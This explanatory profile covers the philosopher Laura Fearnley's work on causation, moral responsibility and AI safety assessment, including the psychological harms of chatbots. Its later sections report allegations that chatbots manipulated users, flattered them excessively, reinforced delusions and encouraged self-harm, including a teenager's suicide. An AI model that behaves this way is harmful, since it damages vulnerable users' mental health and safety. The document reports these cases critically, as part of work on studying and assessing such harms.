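# Laura Fearnley: her career and her work on causation, responsibility and AI safety

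## Who is Laura Fearnley, and what does she do at York?

Laura Fearnley is a philosopher at the University of York who works on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). She trained in moral philosophy and the philosophy of causation, which asks what it takes for one thing to bring about another. She has written on when people are responsible for what they do or fail to do. More recently, often with co-authors, she has written on what "safety" should mean for systems that contain AI. Her doctorate dates from 2023, and most of her work on AI has appeared since the start of 2025.

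### From Glasgow to York

Fearnley took her doctorate at the University of Glasgow. She outlined the project for the Scottish Graduate School for Arts and Humanities in *The connection between counterfactuals and morality* (Fearnley, 2019). Counterfactuals are claims about what would have happened had things gone differently. She asked whether throwing a life-vest to a drowning friend is more praiseworthy if the thrower would have jumped into the sea had that been necessary. She thought ethicists were increasingly inclined to answer no, and she wanted to argue the opposite.

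By the time she finished, causation had become central to the project. Glasgow awarded the degree in 2023, with Robert Cowan and Neil McDonnell as supervisors. *What would have been and what should have been* (Fearnley, 2023) defends the claim that facts about morality and facts about causation depend on each other. Her entry on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, also lists a 2022 article on praiseworthiness in the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

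According to the University of York's *Our team* page, Fearnley joined several projects on the ethics of technology during her PhD, and these led her to specialise in AI. From November 2021 to November 2023, Glasgow's Centre for the Study of Perceptual Experience ran a project on augmented reality, which lays computer-generated images over a person's view of their surroundings. The Royal Society of Edinburgh funded it, and academics from several fields worked on it with companies and regulators. On PhilPeople, Fearnley lists the resulting policy report among her works, but the entry doesn't specify what she contributed.

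Her first post after the doctorate was at Charles University in Prague, where she worked on roles and responsibility before moving to York. York's public pages give no start date, but she had very probably arrived by the spring of 2025. By 1 April 2025, the repository that York shares with Leeds and Sheffield held two preprints (papers released before formal publication) under her name (White Rose Research Online, *Items where authors include "Fearnley, Laura Christina Anne"*, 2025), and one of them gives York as her affiliation.

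Laura Fearnley is a Research Associate in Safe and Ethical AI and works at York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Her post is in the Department of Computer Science, according to the White Rose University Consortium's *Dr Laura Fearnley* page. She is also research co-lead of SAINTS, York's doctoral training centre for safe AI systems. In *Meet Dr Laura Fearnley*, an interview on the SAINTS blog, she said this second role makes her part of the core management team. She helps set the long-term research strategy and keep the interdisciplinary work in line with the training centre's aims.

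### What the Centre does

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy studies how to show that machines using AI to act with some independence are safe enough to use. Applications include cars, ships, mining and hospital software. Staff also advise regulators and help write technical standards. John McDermid, the centre's director, has worked on the safety of computer-controlled systems for almost forty years. Simon Burton, who holds the chair in systems safety, led the development of an international specification on AI in road vehicles.

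Several funders pay for this work. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity concerned with engineering safety, supported the Centre's forerunner, the £12 million Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which ran from 2018 to 2024. A research fellowship at the Centre is still named after the Foundation. SAINTS has £16.2 million from UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding body. The defence company BAE Systems funds one of the research students. The University of York does not name a core funder for the Centre or say which budget pays for Fearnley's post.

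Her colleagues work in system safety, the engineering discipline of designing systems so that the risk of harm they pose is acceptable. All of her work on AI uses the discipline's terms, which can be explained using the example of a lift in a block of flats.

A lift car could fall, which would probably kill someone, but several ropes and an emergency brake make this very unlikely. The doors could also close on somebody's arm, which happens more often and leaves a bruise. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so an engineer has to consider both for each accident. Neither risk can be zero while people use the lift, so the engineer aims for *acceptable risk*, a level that people judge tolerable for this lift in this use.

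*Safety assurance* uses load tests, brake tests and a maintenance plan to produce justified confidence that the lift stays within that level. The results go into the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. The top claim might read "this lift is acceptably safe for carrying up to eight people in this building". Narrower claims support it, such as "the brake holds a full car if the ropes fail", and each of those rests on a document, such as the brake test report. If builders start filling the lift with rubble, the argument no longer covers what they are doing, even though the machinery hasn't changed.

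*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, gives an account close to this one. It is one of the two 2025 preprints Fearnley co-wrote, and it adds two requirements. A regulator or an independent assessor must review the case and may refuse approval. The makers must also have reduced each risk as far as possible, as well as below a threshold, whether by making the accident rarer or by making it less harmful, as a sprinkler system does for a fire.

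AI makes the argument harder to build. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the lift's door sensor with a camera and a machine-learning model, software that has learned from example pictures to recognise a person in the doorway. The claim "the doors will not close on anyone" now depends on those pictures, including whether they showed small children, wheelchairs, or someone in a dark coat in poor light. Engineers cannot check the claim just by reading the software, because nobody wrote its rules by hand. Ryan and colleagues also point to a collection of more than 400 standards for AI, but still find no consensus on good engineering practice for safety-critical systems that use it.

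This helps explain why a group of safety engineers would hire a moral philosopher. A safety case is a technical document, but it has to use the value-laden words "acceptable" and "harm" before any testing can start. York describes her job as identifying AI-related harms, tracing accountability and assuring transparency. *Risk of What?*, the other preprint from early 2025, addresses which harms belong in such an assessment, and she is the first of its ten authors.

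### Working with engineers, lawyers and doctors

Fearnley's most frequent co-authors at York are safety engineers. Philippa Ryan has spent more than 25 years on safety-critical software, in industry and universities. Ibrahim Habli, the Centre's research director and the director of SAINTS, came from systems and software engineering and now works mainly on AI in healthcare and vehicles. McDermid also co-wrote the responsibility preprint, as did Joanna Al-Qaddoumi and Phillip Morgan of York Law School.

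The responsibility preprint is a fair example of these groups' work. After an accident with an AI system, it is often unclear who is responsible, because dozens of people shaped the system and its operator may have had little control. Ryan and colleagues propose settling as much of this as possible beforehand, using diagrams included in the safety case. Each entry records which actor is responsible, in what sense, and for which decision, action or omission. An AI system can appear as an actor, but only people and institutions can be morally responsible. The team tried the method on a fatal collision between an autonomous car and a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and on a clinical tool with biased data. They concede that nobody could record every decision that affects safety, so the diagrams cover only the main relationships. How useful the diagrams are therefore depends on choosing the right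 relationships in advance, which seems to me the weak spot of any such method.

Her main medical collaboration is a review of AI in endoscopy, the examination of the gut with a camera. *Artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Olabintan, Fearnley and colleagues, 2025) looks at software that marks possible polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) during a colonoscopy, and software that assesses whether a polyp is the dangerous kind. Fearnley and Olaolu Olabintan, a gastroenterology researcher at King's College Hospital in London, are joint first authors and wrote the text. The idea came from Olabintan and senior colleagues. The other authors include Habli and Raquel Iniesta, who works in biostatistics at King's College London.

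The medical evidence they collected is mixed. Detection software finds more polyps in controlled trials, but a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies from ordinary practice found no significant improvement. Reported false-positive rates range from 1.44% to 3.40%, and the software misses or misclassifies up to 1.03% of lesions. In one study, trainees who used it moved their eyes less across the screen and watched the places where they expected an alert. Expert bodies that reviewed the evidence in 2025 disagreed. A *British Medical Journal* panel weakly advised against routine use, the European endoscopy society weakly advised in favour, and the American gastroenterology association made no recommendation.

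The second half of the review, on responsibility, reflects Fearnley's field. At present the endoscopist is responsible for whatever happens during the procedure. Olabintan and colleagues think this fits badly when the error may lie in the training data or in how a hospital installed the software, and they want developers, hospitals and regulators to be held responsible for their parts as well. They argue that sharing responsibility among so many parties need not leave each with very little. They draw on what the philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the "pie fallacy", the mistake of treating responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that a bigger share for one party means a smaller share for another. Two people who jointly push a car off a cliff, for example, are not each half to blame. The argument works in principle, but in practice somebody still has to find out what each party contributed. For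 that, the review relies on audit trails and oversight committees that hospitals would mostly have to create.

### Missing data in a diabetes predictor

The most technical paper Fearnley has co-written is *Does Not Impute!*, about an AI system that predicts which further conditions a patient with diabetes is likely to develop. The researchr bibliography lists its authors as Ryan, Berk Ozturk, Fearnley, Tom Lawton and Habli, in that order. It appeared in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops. Proceedings* (2026), a volume from six workshops held in Stockholm on 9 September 2025. The volume's contents list places it in the workshop on AI safety engineering.

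The other four authors had worked on such a predictor before. In *The impact of training data shortfalls on diabetes comorbidity predictor*, Ryan, Ozturk and colleagues (2023) presented it as an independent second opinion on a patient, with high blood pressure as the example condition. Fearnley was new to the team, which suggests that she joined to work on the "ethical implications" in the 2025 paper's subtitle, though this is only an inference from the author list.

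The problem starts with gaps in medical records. Imputing a value means filling a gap with an estimate, such as the average result among patients who have one. Developers often do this, or add wholly artificial records, because many learning methods work poorly with missing values and some groups of patients are rare in the data. But a blank may carry information. A doctor may have skipped a test because the patient was plainly well, or the patient may have been too ill to take it.

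In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 800 have a kidney test on file, and 10% of them later develop kidney disease. The other 200 never had the test, many because they were too unwell to attend, and 20% of them develop the disease. If a developer fills in the average test result for all 200, a model given only the completed table cannot distinguish them from tested patients with average results. It will tend to underestimate the risk for the group more likely to develop the disease.

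The five authors examined how leaving the gaps unfilled affects the predictor's performance, and whether it is ethical. Either choice raises ethical problems. Artificial data can help patients whom the records represent poorly, because a model with few examples of a group tends to perform badly for that group. But the filled-in values are guesses about real people, and they can erase a sign of illness that was in the record. Filling gaps is a routine step in preparing data, but a safety case needs to justify it separately, with evidence about why the values are missing.

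### Her public views

In the SAINTS interview, Fearnley named synthetic data, which a computer generates instead of collecting from the world, as her next research topic. She thinks it can reduce bias, protect people's privacy and enlarge a dataset in a controlled way. She wants to know what its drawbacks are, when its use is responsible and which safeguards would keep predictions fair and transparent.

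She also recommended a 2023 paper by Lazar and Stone, *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, which argues that a machine-learning system's prediction can itself be unjust, apart from any harm that follows when somebody acts on it. This fits a little awkwardly with the safety engineering around her, because a safety case covers harms and their likelihood, and would not include an unjust prediction that never hurts anyone. Fearnley praised the paper as an example of good philosophical work on AI, which doesn't amount to saying that safety engineers should adopt its conclusion.

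She joked that one use of philosophy in building safe systems is to make sure engineers don't "reinvent the trolley problem with real trolleys". The trolley problem is a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. She said that working with technical colleagues is essential to developing AI responsibly, and that she enjoys the point where theory meets practice. She is proudest of the feminist reading groups and conferences on minorities in philosophy that she organised to make room for people the discipline tends to leave out.

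Fearnley is both hopeful and worried about AI's future. She thinks it could speed up science, widen access to education and healthcare, help with climate change and take over tedious work. She worries about misuse, the concentration of power, and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. She expects the stakes to rise as the systems become more capable, and she wants people to ask what AI should do and "who gets to decide". She gave no probabilities or dates, and did not rank the dangers.

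Worries about misalignment and concentrated power are usually about general-purpose AI, but her joint work at York deals with narrower systems. Ryan and colleagues restrict their method to systems built for a specific task and set aside general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. The endoscopy and diabetes papers also deal with single-purpose tools.

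## What has she argued about causation and moral responsibility?

In her thesis, Fearnley argues that moral facts and causal facts depend on each other. The idea that moral facts depend partly on causal ones is familiar. Nobody would blame you for a robbery in a town you had never heard of, because nothing you did or failed to do contributed to it. Fearnley complains that moral philosophers accept this but say little about which causal facts matter. Her claim about the reverse dependence is much more controversial. She thinks that whether one thing caused another can depend on promises, customs and rules, whereas many philosophers think causation is part of the structure of the world and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

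### What makes something a cause

She works with two accounts of causation. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that c caused e if c and e are distinct events that both happened, and e would not have happened without c. James Woodward's interventionism, from 2003, holds roughly that c is a cause of e if some intervention on c would change e. An intervention, like an ideal experiment, alters c and affects everything else only through c.

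Both accounts rely on what would have happened otherwise, and they count too many things as causes. A forest fire wouldn't have happened without the lightning or without oxygen, but a forest ranger wouldn't name oxygen as the cause.

*Causal realism* is the view that causal facts hold independently of anyone's mind. A realist can say that oxygen is a cause like any other, but one we don't usually mention. Lewis took this position. *Normativism* is the view that norms help determine what the causes are. In a simple version, a cause is something abnormal that the effect depended on. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen, so the relevant norms include moral duties, manners, laws and the proper working of machines. A lightning strike can therefore count as a cause, but oxygen in the air can't, because its presence is normal.

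Some of the evidence for normativism comes from experiments. In one, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told people about a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. The department let assistants take pens and told professors not to, although both groups took them. People were much more likely to agree that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

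A realist can accept this result, because it concerns causal judgements rather than causation itself. On Fearnley's account, the normativist replies that the best explanation of these judgements is that they are true. Another possible explanation is that people use "caused" to say who was at fault, but a later experiment by Knobe and Christopher Hitchcock makes this less plausible. In their story, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch a battery, and only one of them is supposed to touch it. People said the other wire caused the short circuit, though a wire can't be morally at fault. Still, the step from how people talk to what causation is remains the most doubtful part of the case for normativism.

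Philosophers usually think that realists, who hold that causation is independent of us, cannot let it depend on norms, since norms seem to come from us. Fearnley thinks this is only partly right, because some norms don't depend on us. Glasgow gets more winter rain than Milan whether or not anyone notices. A realist could therefore say that a dry Glasgow winter caused a rise in chest complaints, and that its being unusual is part of what made it the cause. But a realist cannot appeal to social norms. If McEnroe refuses to shake hands after a tennis match and his opponent throws up his arms, the refusal counts as the cause because players expect a handshake. Fearnley concludes that a theory that can use every kind of norm does better, and she accepts that causation is then not wholly independent of us.

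### Choosing a causal model

Woodward considers himself a modest realist, so his theory is a good test of her view. The theory uses causal models, which are sets of variables joined by equations. In one of Fearnley's examples, a cat and a possum both pounce on a fly. The cat is quicker and eats it, but if the cat had stayed still, the possum would have eaten it. Lewis's simple test wrongly implies that the cat's pounce did not cause the fly's death, because the fly would have died anyway.

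Let C be 1 if the cat pounces and 0 if it doesn't, let P do the same for the possum, and let F be 1 if one of them eats the fly. The smallest model has a single equation:

F = C or P

Woodward's test lets us set the other variables to any value that would leave the actual result unchanged, and then alter the suspected cause. We can set C to 0, because the possum would still get the fly. Changing P from 1 to 0 now saves the fly, so the possum comes out as a cause of its death, which is wrong. A larger model adds T (the cat traps the fly) and U (the possum traps it):

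T = C

U = P and not T

F = T or U

In the actual case, T is 1 and U is 0. To test the possum, we have to keep T at 1, because the fly would live if T changed to 0 while U was 0. With T at 1, the fly dies whatever the possum does, so the possum is not a cause. To test the cat, we hold U at 0 and change C from 1 to 0. Then T becomes 0 and the fly lives, so the cat is a cause.

The larger model gives the right answer, but a realist needs an objective reason to prefer it. Woodward suggests choosing variables whose causal links are *stable*, meaning they would still hold if background conditions changed. The link between the cat trapping the fly and the fly's death survives changes in the animals' speed and timing, but the smaller model's direct link from the pounce to the death doesn't.

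Fearnley argues that nobody can measure stability without norms, because someone must first decide what belongs in the background and which changes to it matter. Her example is Hollie, who parks in a busy car park, forgets to buy a permit and gets a ticket. If the other drivers had parked haphazardly, Hollie would have found no space and got no ticket. We still treat their tidy parking as background because drivers are supposed to park between the lines. The same norm determines which changes we should consider. It is useful to ask whether Hollie would have got a ticket with fewer attendants on duty, but not what would have happened if everyone had parked at random.

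A second criterion allows only *serious possibilities* into the model. If McEnroe loses a match, we needn't consider what would have happened had he served 100 miles an hour faster than usual. Fearnley thinks the criterion is sensible for ruling possibilities out but gives little help in choosing which to include, since any speed from very slow to slightly above his best is a serious possibility. To learn why he lost, we compare his serve that day with his normal serve. Likewise, if someone goes to a job interview dressed as a chicken and is turned down, we compare the costume with ordinary interview clothes, which are a matter of convention.

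Woodward has a good reply. People may choose the variables for their own reasons, but once they have chosen, which variables depend on which is a fact about the world. The parking and tennis examples do not refute this. They may show only that norms guide us to questions worth asking, and even a question about a very slow serve has a true answer.

Her reply concerns what it means for something *not* to happen. Suppose A poisons B's coffee, and we say that B would have lived if A hadn't. This is true only if we imagine A doing something harmless instead, such as watching television, rather than shooting B or using slightly less poison. Fearnley proposes that we imagine a normal event in place of the abnormal one, which would bring norms into the dependence that Woodward calls objective. This is a stronger challenge to realism than her other arguments, but she says that she does not defend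 it thoroughly.

### Causal models for moral machines

At the time, Fearnley had applied this work to AI only in a short workshop paper, *Norms and Causation in Artificial Morality* (2023). It discusses artificial moral agents, which are systems that make morally significant decisions. She starts with software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Such systems have given people with low incomes high risk scores because low income correlates with reoffending. Many researchers therefore want these systems to reason about causes, often using models like Woodward's.

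A bad model would then lead to bad moral decisions. Suppose a patient dies unexpectedly and a system has to work out why. If its model includes the doctor's failure to give a drug, the system will count that failure as a cause. If the model also includes the hospital porter's failure to give the drug, the system will count that as a cause too, since the patient would have lived if the porter had given it. Causal responsibility is usually a condition of blame, so the system would have some reason to blame the porter.

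She argues that a model should include abnormal occurrences and leave out normal ones. Porters don't normally give drugs and aren't supposed to, so the model should leave out the porter's failure to give them. She doesn't use stability or serious possibility as criteria here.

The criterion works well when what usually happens agrees with what should happen. In many hospitals, though, staff are routinely overworked, which is usual but not how things should be. Fearnley says in the thesis that normativists weigh such considerations against each other to reach an overall judgement, and she admits that they have not dealt adequately with the resulting ambiguity. People may manage with a rough judgement, but a programmer would have to specify how to do the weighing. Relying on statistical norms could also bring back the original problem, because they are patterns in the data, and a pattern in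 the data is what made the risk scores unfair.

### Responsibility for failing to act

The porter case illustrates a general difficulty. A friend promises to feed your fish while you are away but forgets, and the fish dies. It would have lived if your friend had fed it, but also if your neighbour or Bono had. In the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Henne et al. treat this as a version of what they call the selection problem. In their example, Mary fails to water a plant and it dies. Anyone who counts her failure as a cause of its death seems bound to count George Bush's failure to water it as well.

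Two claims make the problem pressing for ethics. The first is that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they are causally responsible for it. The second is that people can be morally responsible for what results from their failures to act. Anyone who accepts both needs an account of when a failure to act makes someone causally responsible. Some philosophers reject the first claim instead. Fearnley doesn't argue for either claim, and offers her account to people who already accept both.

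She returned to the problem in *Causal Responsibility through Omission* (*American Philosophical Quarterly*, 2026). In the example from its PhilPeople abstract, a cook who forgets to salt the soup is causally responsible for its bland taste, but failing to wear pink while cooking doesn't make the cook responsible for anything.

Lewis's test gives the right answer about the taste, because salt would have changed it and a pink shirt wouldn't. But suppose a child playing outside would have come in to look at the shirt. By Lewis's test, my not wearing pink is then a cause of the child's staying in the garden. Almost any failure to act makes some difference like this, so Fearnley objects that the test makes us causally responsible through countless things we never did. She wants to count only the omissions that reflect a person's agency.

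The obvious repair is to count an omission as a cause only if it breaks a norm, which would include a cook's failure to salt the soup but exclude someone's failure to wear pink. Fearnley rejects this for two reasons. First, some omissions seem to be causes though they break no norm, as when a cook making up a dish forgets an ingredient that would have improved it. Second, some norms are pernicious. In a household where everyone expects the wife to cook, this analysis would make her the cause of a bland dinner but not her husband, even though he was standing next to the salt and could have added it.

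This position is surprising because normativism's success with omissions was one of the main points in its favour in the earlier chapters. It also counts against her workshop paper, whose criterion would include a hospital's bad norms in the model.

Her own answer is *causal stability*, the extent to which a causal link would survive changes in background conditions while the cause stays fixed. A person is causally responsible for the result of an omission when the link between the omission and the result is relatively stable. The link between the missing salt and the bland soup is stable, because the soup would still be bland with different vegetables, a different size of pot or a different number of guests. The link between the plain shirt and the child staying outside is unstable, because rain would bring the child in even if the shirt were still plain.

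Other people's omissions are harder for Fearnley's account to handle. Suppose my neighbour didn't salt the soup either. The neighbour's failure no longer leads to bland soup if I remember the salt, and mine no longer does if the neighbour walks in and adds some. To call the link from my failure to the bland soup more stable, we have to say that my remembering is a change that matters more than the neighbour's turning up. The natural reason is that cooks normally salt their own soup, but Fearnley cannot give that reason, because she says that stability in this chapter, unlike the notion she used for models, doesn't depend on norms. Her account therefore needs another way to decide which changes count.

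### How much praise people deserve

Her work on praise first appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2022, and she recast it in causal terms for her thesis. It starts from Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits's view that a right action deserves praise if and only if the person did it for the reasons that make it right. Huckleberry Finn believes he is doing wrong when he lies to slave catchers to protect Jim, who has escaped from slavery. According to Arpaly and Markovits, Huck still deserves praise because he is responding to Jim as a person.

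Fearnley thinks this view also needs to say *how much* praise an action deserves and to deal with people who have two motives, either of which would have been enough on its own.

Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder answer the first demand by measuring how strong a desire for the good an action shows. Fearnley objects with the case of two colleagues, Lola and Kirke, who each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF. Kirke badly wants to keep the money and spends hours talking himself out of it, while Lola gives hers away at once. If Kirke's good desire has a strength of 50 against a selfish desire of 49, and Lola's good desire has a strength of 40 with nothing opposing it, then Kirke deserves more praise by Arpaly and Schroeder's measure. Fearnley thinks it would be wrong to give Lola less credit because she wasn't tempted.

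Fearnley's example for the second demand is a politician who volunteers at a food bank both because she wants to help and because it is good for her career. On the right-reasons view, she seems to deserve credit, since one of her motives is good. But if the newspapers had planned to call her a hypocrite for volunteering, her motives would have conflicted and she might have stayed at home, so it was partly luck that she did the right thing.

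The fix for both is to ask what the person would have done in different circumstances. She deserves praise only if she does the right thing for the right reasons and would also do so in a range of other normal circumstances. The more such circumstances there are, the more praise she deserves. To compare Lola and Kirke, we ask which of them would still have given the money if tired, irritable or unable to find their bank details. Bad publicity is a normal circumstance for politicians, so the politician deserves no praise if it would often override her concern for the poor.

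In the thesis, Fearnley calls this *causal robustness*. As with stability, we change the background conditions and see whether the causal link survives, but we no longer hold the cause fixed. In the soup example, we assumed throughout that I had forgotten the salt, but the politician's wish to help may itself fade when conditions change, and that counts against her.

One objection is that only the motives people actually had should matter. Markovits imagines a dog-lover who risks his life to save some strangers, but who would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same moment. It seems mean to deny him credit because of something that never happened. Fearnley agrees, and says that on her account he still deserves credit, because it would be far from normal for his dog to need rescuing just then. For the same reason, a woman who runs a marathon for charity deserves no less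 credit just because she would have dropped out if she had broken her ankle.

This deals with the freak cases, but someone who thinks that only actual motives matter will also object to ordinary alternatives. Fearnley's better answer to that person is that the alternatives don't themselves make an action praiseworthy. They are a way of finding out how strong the actual motive was, much as bending a beam shows how strong it is.

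However, the restriction to normal circumstances creates a problem. Danger is normal in a war zone, so an aid worker there would have to be ready to act well under fire to earn the credit that someone in a quiet town gets for much less. Fearnley says that the threshold is moderate and gives no exact number of circumstances, but this doesn't help the aid worker, whose problem is how hard the circumstances are rather than how many there are.

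### Is the argument circular?

At the end of the thesis, Fearnley raises the objection that her argument leads to a circle, in which causal facts depend on moral facts and moral facts depend on causal facts. Such a circle would make it hard to see how either kind of fact could be determined, but she denies that her argument leads to one.

The strongest support for her denial is that the moral facts that help determine what caused an outcome are different from the facts about who is responsible for it. In the case of the pens, a rule forbids professors from taking them. The rule helps make the professor's action a cause of the shortage, which in turn helps make the professor responsible for it. But the rule existed before anyone took a pen, and it doesn't depend on who caused the shortage or who is responsible for it.

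This works less well when the rule is itself about causing things. Suppose a factory releases waste into a river and the only relevant rule is "do not cause harm". Whether the factory broke the rule depends on whether the waste caused harm. For a normativist, that depends on whether releasing it was abnormal. If only breaking the rule could make it abnormal, the reasoning is circular. Usually there is another norm to appeal to, such as a legal limit or what factories normally release.

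The problem is more general for utilitarians, who think that what we ought to do depends on the effects of our actions. They need to know what causes what before they can say which actions are wrong, so they could use statistical norms to identify causes, but not moral ones. Fearnley takes ordinary moral claims for granted and does not commit to a moral theory. Her reply to the charge of circularity is therefore easier to defend if some duties, such as keeping promises, do not depend on their effects.

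## Which harms does she think AI safety assessments should cover?

Fearnley gives her fullest answer in *Risk of What?*, a January 2025 draft written with nine York colleagues, including Cairns, Habli, McDermid, Ryan and the philosopher Tom Stoneham. She and her co-authors argue that a safety assessment of an AI system should cover psychological harm as well as physical harm, but not systemic harm, meaning widespread damage to communities, institutions or social structures. In March 2026 White Rose Research Online still listed the draft only as a preprint, and no revised or published version seems to have appeared since.

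Their argument starts with the history of system safety, which spread through industries such as nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and the 1980s. The machines of that period followed fixed rules and did one job, so engineers worried about injury, property damage and, later, pollution. Almost everyone agrees that these harms are bad, and they are easy to see and count. Engineers paid some attention to mental strain, but mainly because it leads to accidents. A pilot facing a crowded display may react too slowly, for example, so designers simplify the display to prevent a crash. Fearnley and her co-authors want safety assessments to cover mental harm even when it doesn't lead to an accident.

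Fearnley and colleagues doubt that safety assessments should deal with systemic harms, such as discrimination in the courts, racial bias in healthcare and the erosion of democratic norms, though they don't dispute that these harms are serious. AI systems can cause harm in ways that older machines couldn't, because they can do many jobs across many sectors and their behaviour can change as developers update them. Most discussion of AI's harms has concentrated on the systemic ones. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it included biased outputs and influence on democracy among the "safety-relevant properties" of a system.

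### Why they leave systemic harms out

One practical reason is that systemic harms make every step of an assessment harder: identifying the possible harms, working out how likely and how severe each one is, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is because they develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly slanted answers about elections. A tester can examine the answers, but their effect on democracy in ten years also depends on newspapers, parties, laws and rival chatbots.

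The other reason is that the discipline would be overloaded, and Fearnley and colleagues quote two commentators on this point. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, observed in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) that the declaration from that year's AI Safety Summit had stretched "safety" to include human rights and the UN's development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti (2024), technology editor of the news site Semafor, made a similar complaint in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. He asked readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He thought no single organisation or profession could handle every effect of AI, and that treating them all together would drag work on bioweapons into political fights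 over diversity.

Neither Tasioulas nor Albergotti fully supports the draft's position. Tasioulas at least partly welcomed the longer list, because he hoped it meant governments had recognised the focus on existential risk (human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation) as "unduly restrictive". Albergotti's comparison excludes too much, because he describes the agency's job as protecting workers from *physical* harm, and copying that model would leave out psychological harm too.

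But the worry about overload doesn't depend on either of them. If the team assessing a hospital's diagnostic software also had to show that it would not widen inequality, they would be making claims well outside their expertise, and a regulator might reasonably trust the rest of the safety case less.

### The case for psychological harm

Fearnley and colleagues use social media as a precedent, citing research that links it to depression, addiction, disordered eating and poor body image, particularly among the young. Much of this research reports associations, which leaves open how far the platforms cause the problems, but legislators acted anyway. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 defines "harm" as physical or psychological harm. Australia's parliament voted in 2024 to ban under-16s from social media, and the ban took effect in December 2025. Chatbots resemble social media in their global reach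 and heavy use of personal data, so Fearnley and colleagues recommend in their draft that safety engineers follow the legislators and count psychological harm as well as physical harm.

However, the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which drew on lessons from social media, requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and fundamental rights as well as to users' mental well-being. The precedent therefore supports adding psychological harm to AI safety assessments, but gives no reason to leave out systemic harm.

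The draft describes three sources of psychological harm. Its cases come from 2023 and 2024, and some involve products that companies have since replaced.

*Toxic content* is abusive or dangerous material, which a chatbot may produce even when the user's question is innocent. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent prompts containing phrases such as "thinspiration" to ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Google's Bard. The chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of the prompts.

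A system *manipulates* someone when it uses what it has learned about their preferences, biases and moods to influence them, often to keep them using the product. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged one of the chatbots had worsened his isolation and depression and manipulated him into taking his life. The company denied the allegations.

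The example of *burnout* involves Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations with NHS patients by phone. Researchers warned in 2023 that if Dora took all the easy cases, clinicians would see only the difficult ones and might burn out faster, though the researchers had not observed this.

The suicide case is the most shocking of these, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because suicide is a physical harm. Conventional safety engineering already covers it, and treats depression as a step towards that harm, like the pilot's overload. To show that psychological harm matters in its own right, the draft needs cases in which nobody is physically hurt. The claim is still plausible, since few people would call a chatbot safe if it regularly gave its users panic attacks.

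### What the law says now

Fearnley and colleagues quote Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as forbidding systems that distort behaviour where "physical or psychological harms are likely to occur". Those words come from an introductory recital in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, not from Article 5.

The EU adopted a different text in 2024. Article 5 now bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". According to a recital, this includes serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. The adopted text still covers psychological harm, but it fits Fearnley and colleagues' draft less well than the proposal did, because it excludes minor upsets, which they want to count, and includes financial losses, which they would leave to ethics.

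Kentucky became the first US state to sue over an AI chatbot when it brought a case against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI.

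Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the states' claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm, and that the company misled consumers about its safety. The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

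The states' suits against OpenAI followed the social media company Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The states reused the consumer-protection approach they had taken against Meta, the newsletter Platformer reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

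This supports the draft's comparison between chatbots and social media, since states are now pursuing the makers of both over harm to young users. But the claims against OpenAI are still allegations, and they provide little information about engineering. A state could prove that OpenAI misled its customers even if nobody had estimated beforehand how often the harm would occur.

### A low threshold and a bow-tie

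The draft defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, ranging from passing frustration or sadness to a new or worsened mental illness. Fearnley and colleagues considered a higher threshold, such as a medical diagnosis, but thought it would miss much of what users experience.

This wouldn't make every system unsafe, even though all software annoys somebody, because a safe system may still pose acceptable risks. Suppose one conversation in ten leaves a chatbot's user mildly annoyed and one in a million causes lasting distress. An assessor could accept the annoyance because it is trivial. But a service with 50 million conversations a day would cause 50 cases of lasting distress daily, and an assessor might well refuse to approve that.

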